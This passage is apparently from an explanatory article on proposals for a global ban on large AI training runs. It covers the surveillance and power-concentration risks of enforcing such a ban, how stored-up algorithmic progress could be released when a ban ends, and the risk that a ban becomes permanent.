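Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that succeeds in building a superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports of sensitive technology and keep some nuclear research secret. They would limit abuse by giving enforcers narrow powers, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent.

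How intrusive enforcement became would depend on what inspectors had to watch. Monitoring large data centres would affect few people. Tracking tens of thousands of researchers would seriously restrict their freedom, though most people would never notice. But if algorithms improved until a home computer could train a dangerous model, enforcing the ban would mean watching almost everyone. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and consider it wrong in any case.

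The proposed limits on research are partly meant to keep governments from ever having to choose between giving up the ban and accepting the surveillance needed to enforce it. If the limits failed, governments would face that choice. The danger of concentrated power is therefore fairly small at the start of a ban and grows the longer it lasts, unless the limits on research work well.

### What happens when a ban ends

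Like the proposed cap on perplexity, a ban on large training runs would let unused progress build up, and developers could apply all of it at once when the ban ended.

Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and developers normally increase their computing fourfold, for a combined twelvefold gain each year. After a ten-year ban on large training runs alone, better algorithms would multiply the effect of the same amount of computing by 3^10, or about 59,000, which equals nearly four and a half years of normal progress in a single step. If the ban also limited research, so that algorithms improved only 1.3 times a year, the multiple would be about 14, or roughly one year of normal progress. Better chips would increase both figures.

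An authority that still controlled computing could release this progress gradually. It could begin with a limit low enough to offset the better algorithms, then raise it in small steps and test the models at each one. Stored-up progress is therefore a better argument against lifting a ban abruptly than against having one. (Pacing would store up less.)

If the ban collapsed, nobody could arrange a gradual release of the improvements made during it. A country that left the treaty could use them all immediately, and its rivals would hurry to do the same before it got too far ahead. People could then face a faster race than the one they had stopped, with less experience of capable systems. They would be safer than before only if researchers had made enough progress on safeguards during the ban.

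A ban might also fail by lasting too long. Bostrom compares launching advanced AI to getting into cold water, which a swimmer may keep putting off a little longer. Each generation of leaders could find a reason to leave the launch to the next, even after there was good evidence that it was safe. Regular reviews against published conditions for lifting the ban would make this less likely.

Making a ban harder to evade can also make it more likely to become permanent, and vice versa. Bostrom notes that a tightly enforced global ban could become permanent because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. With looser enforcement, development could continue in secret or in the countries least willing to cooperate.
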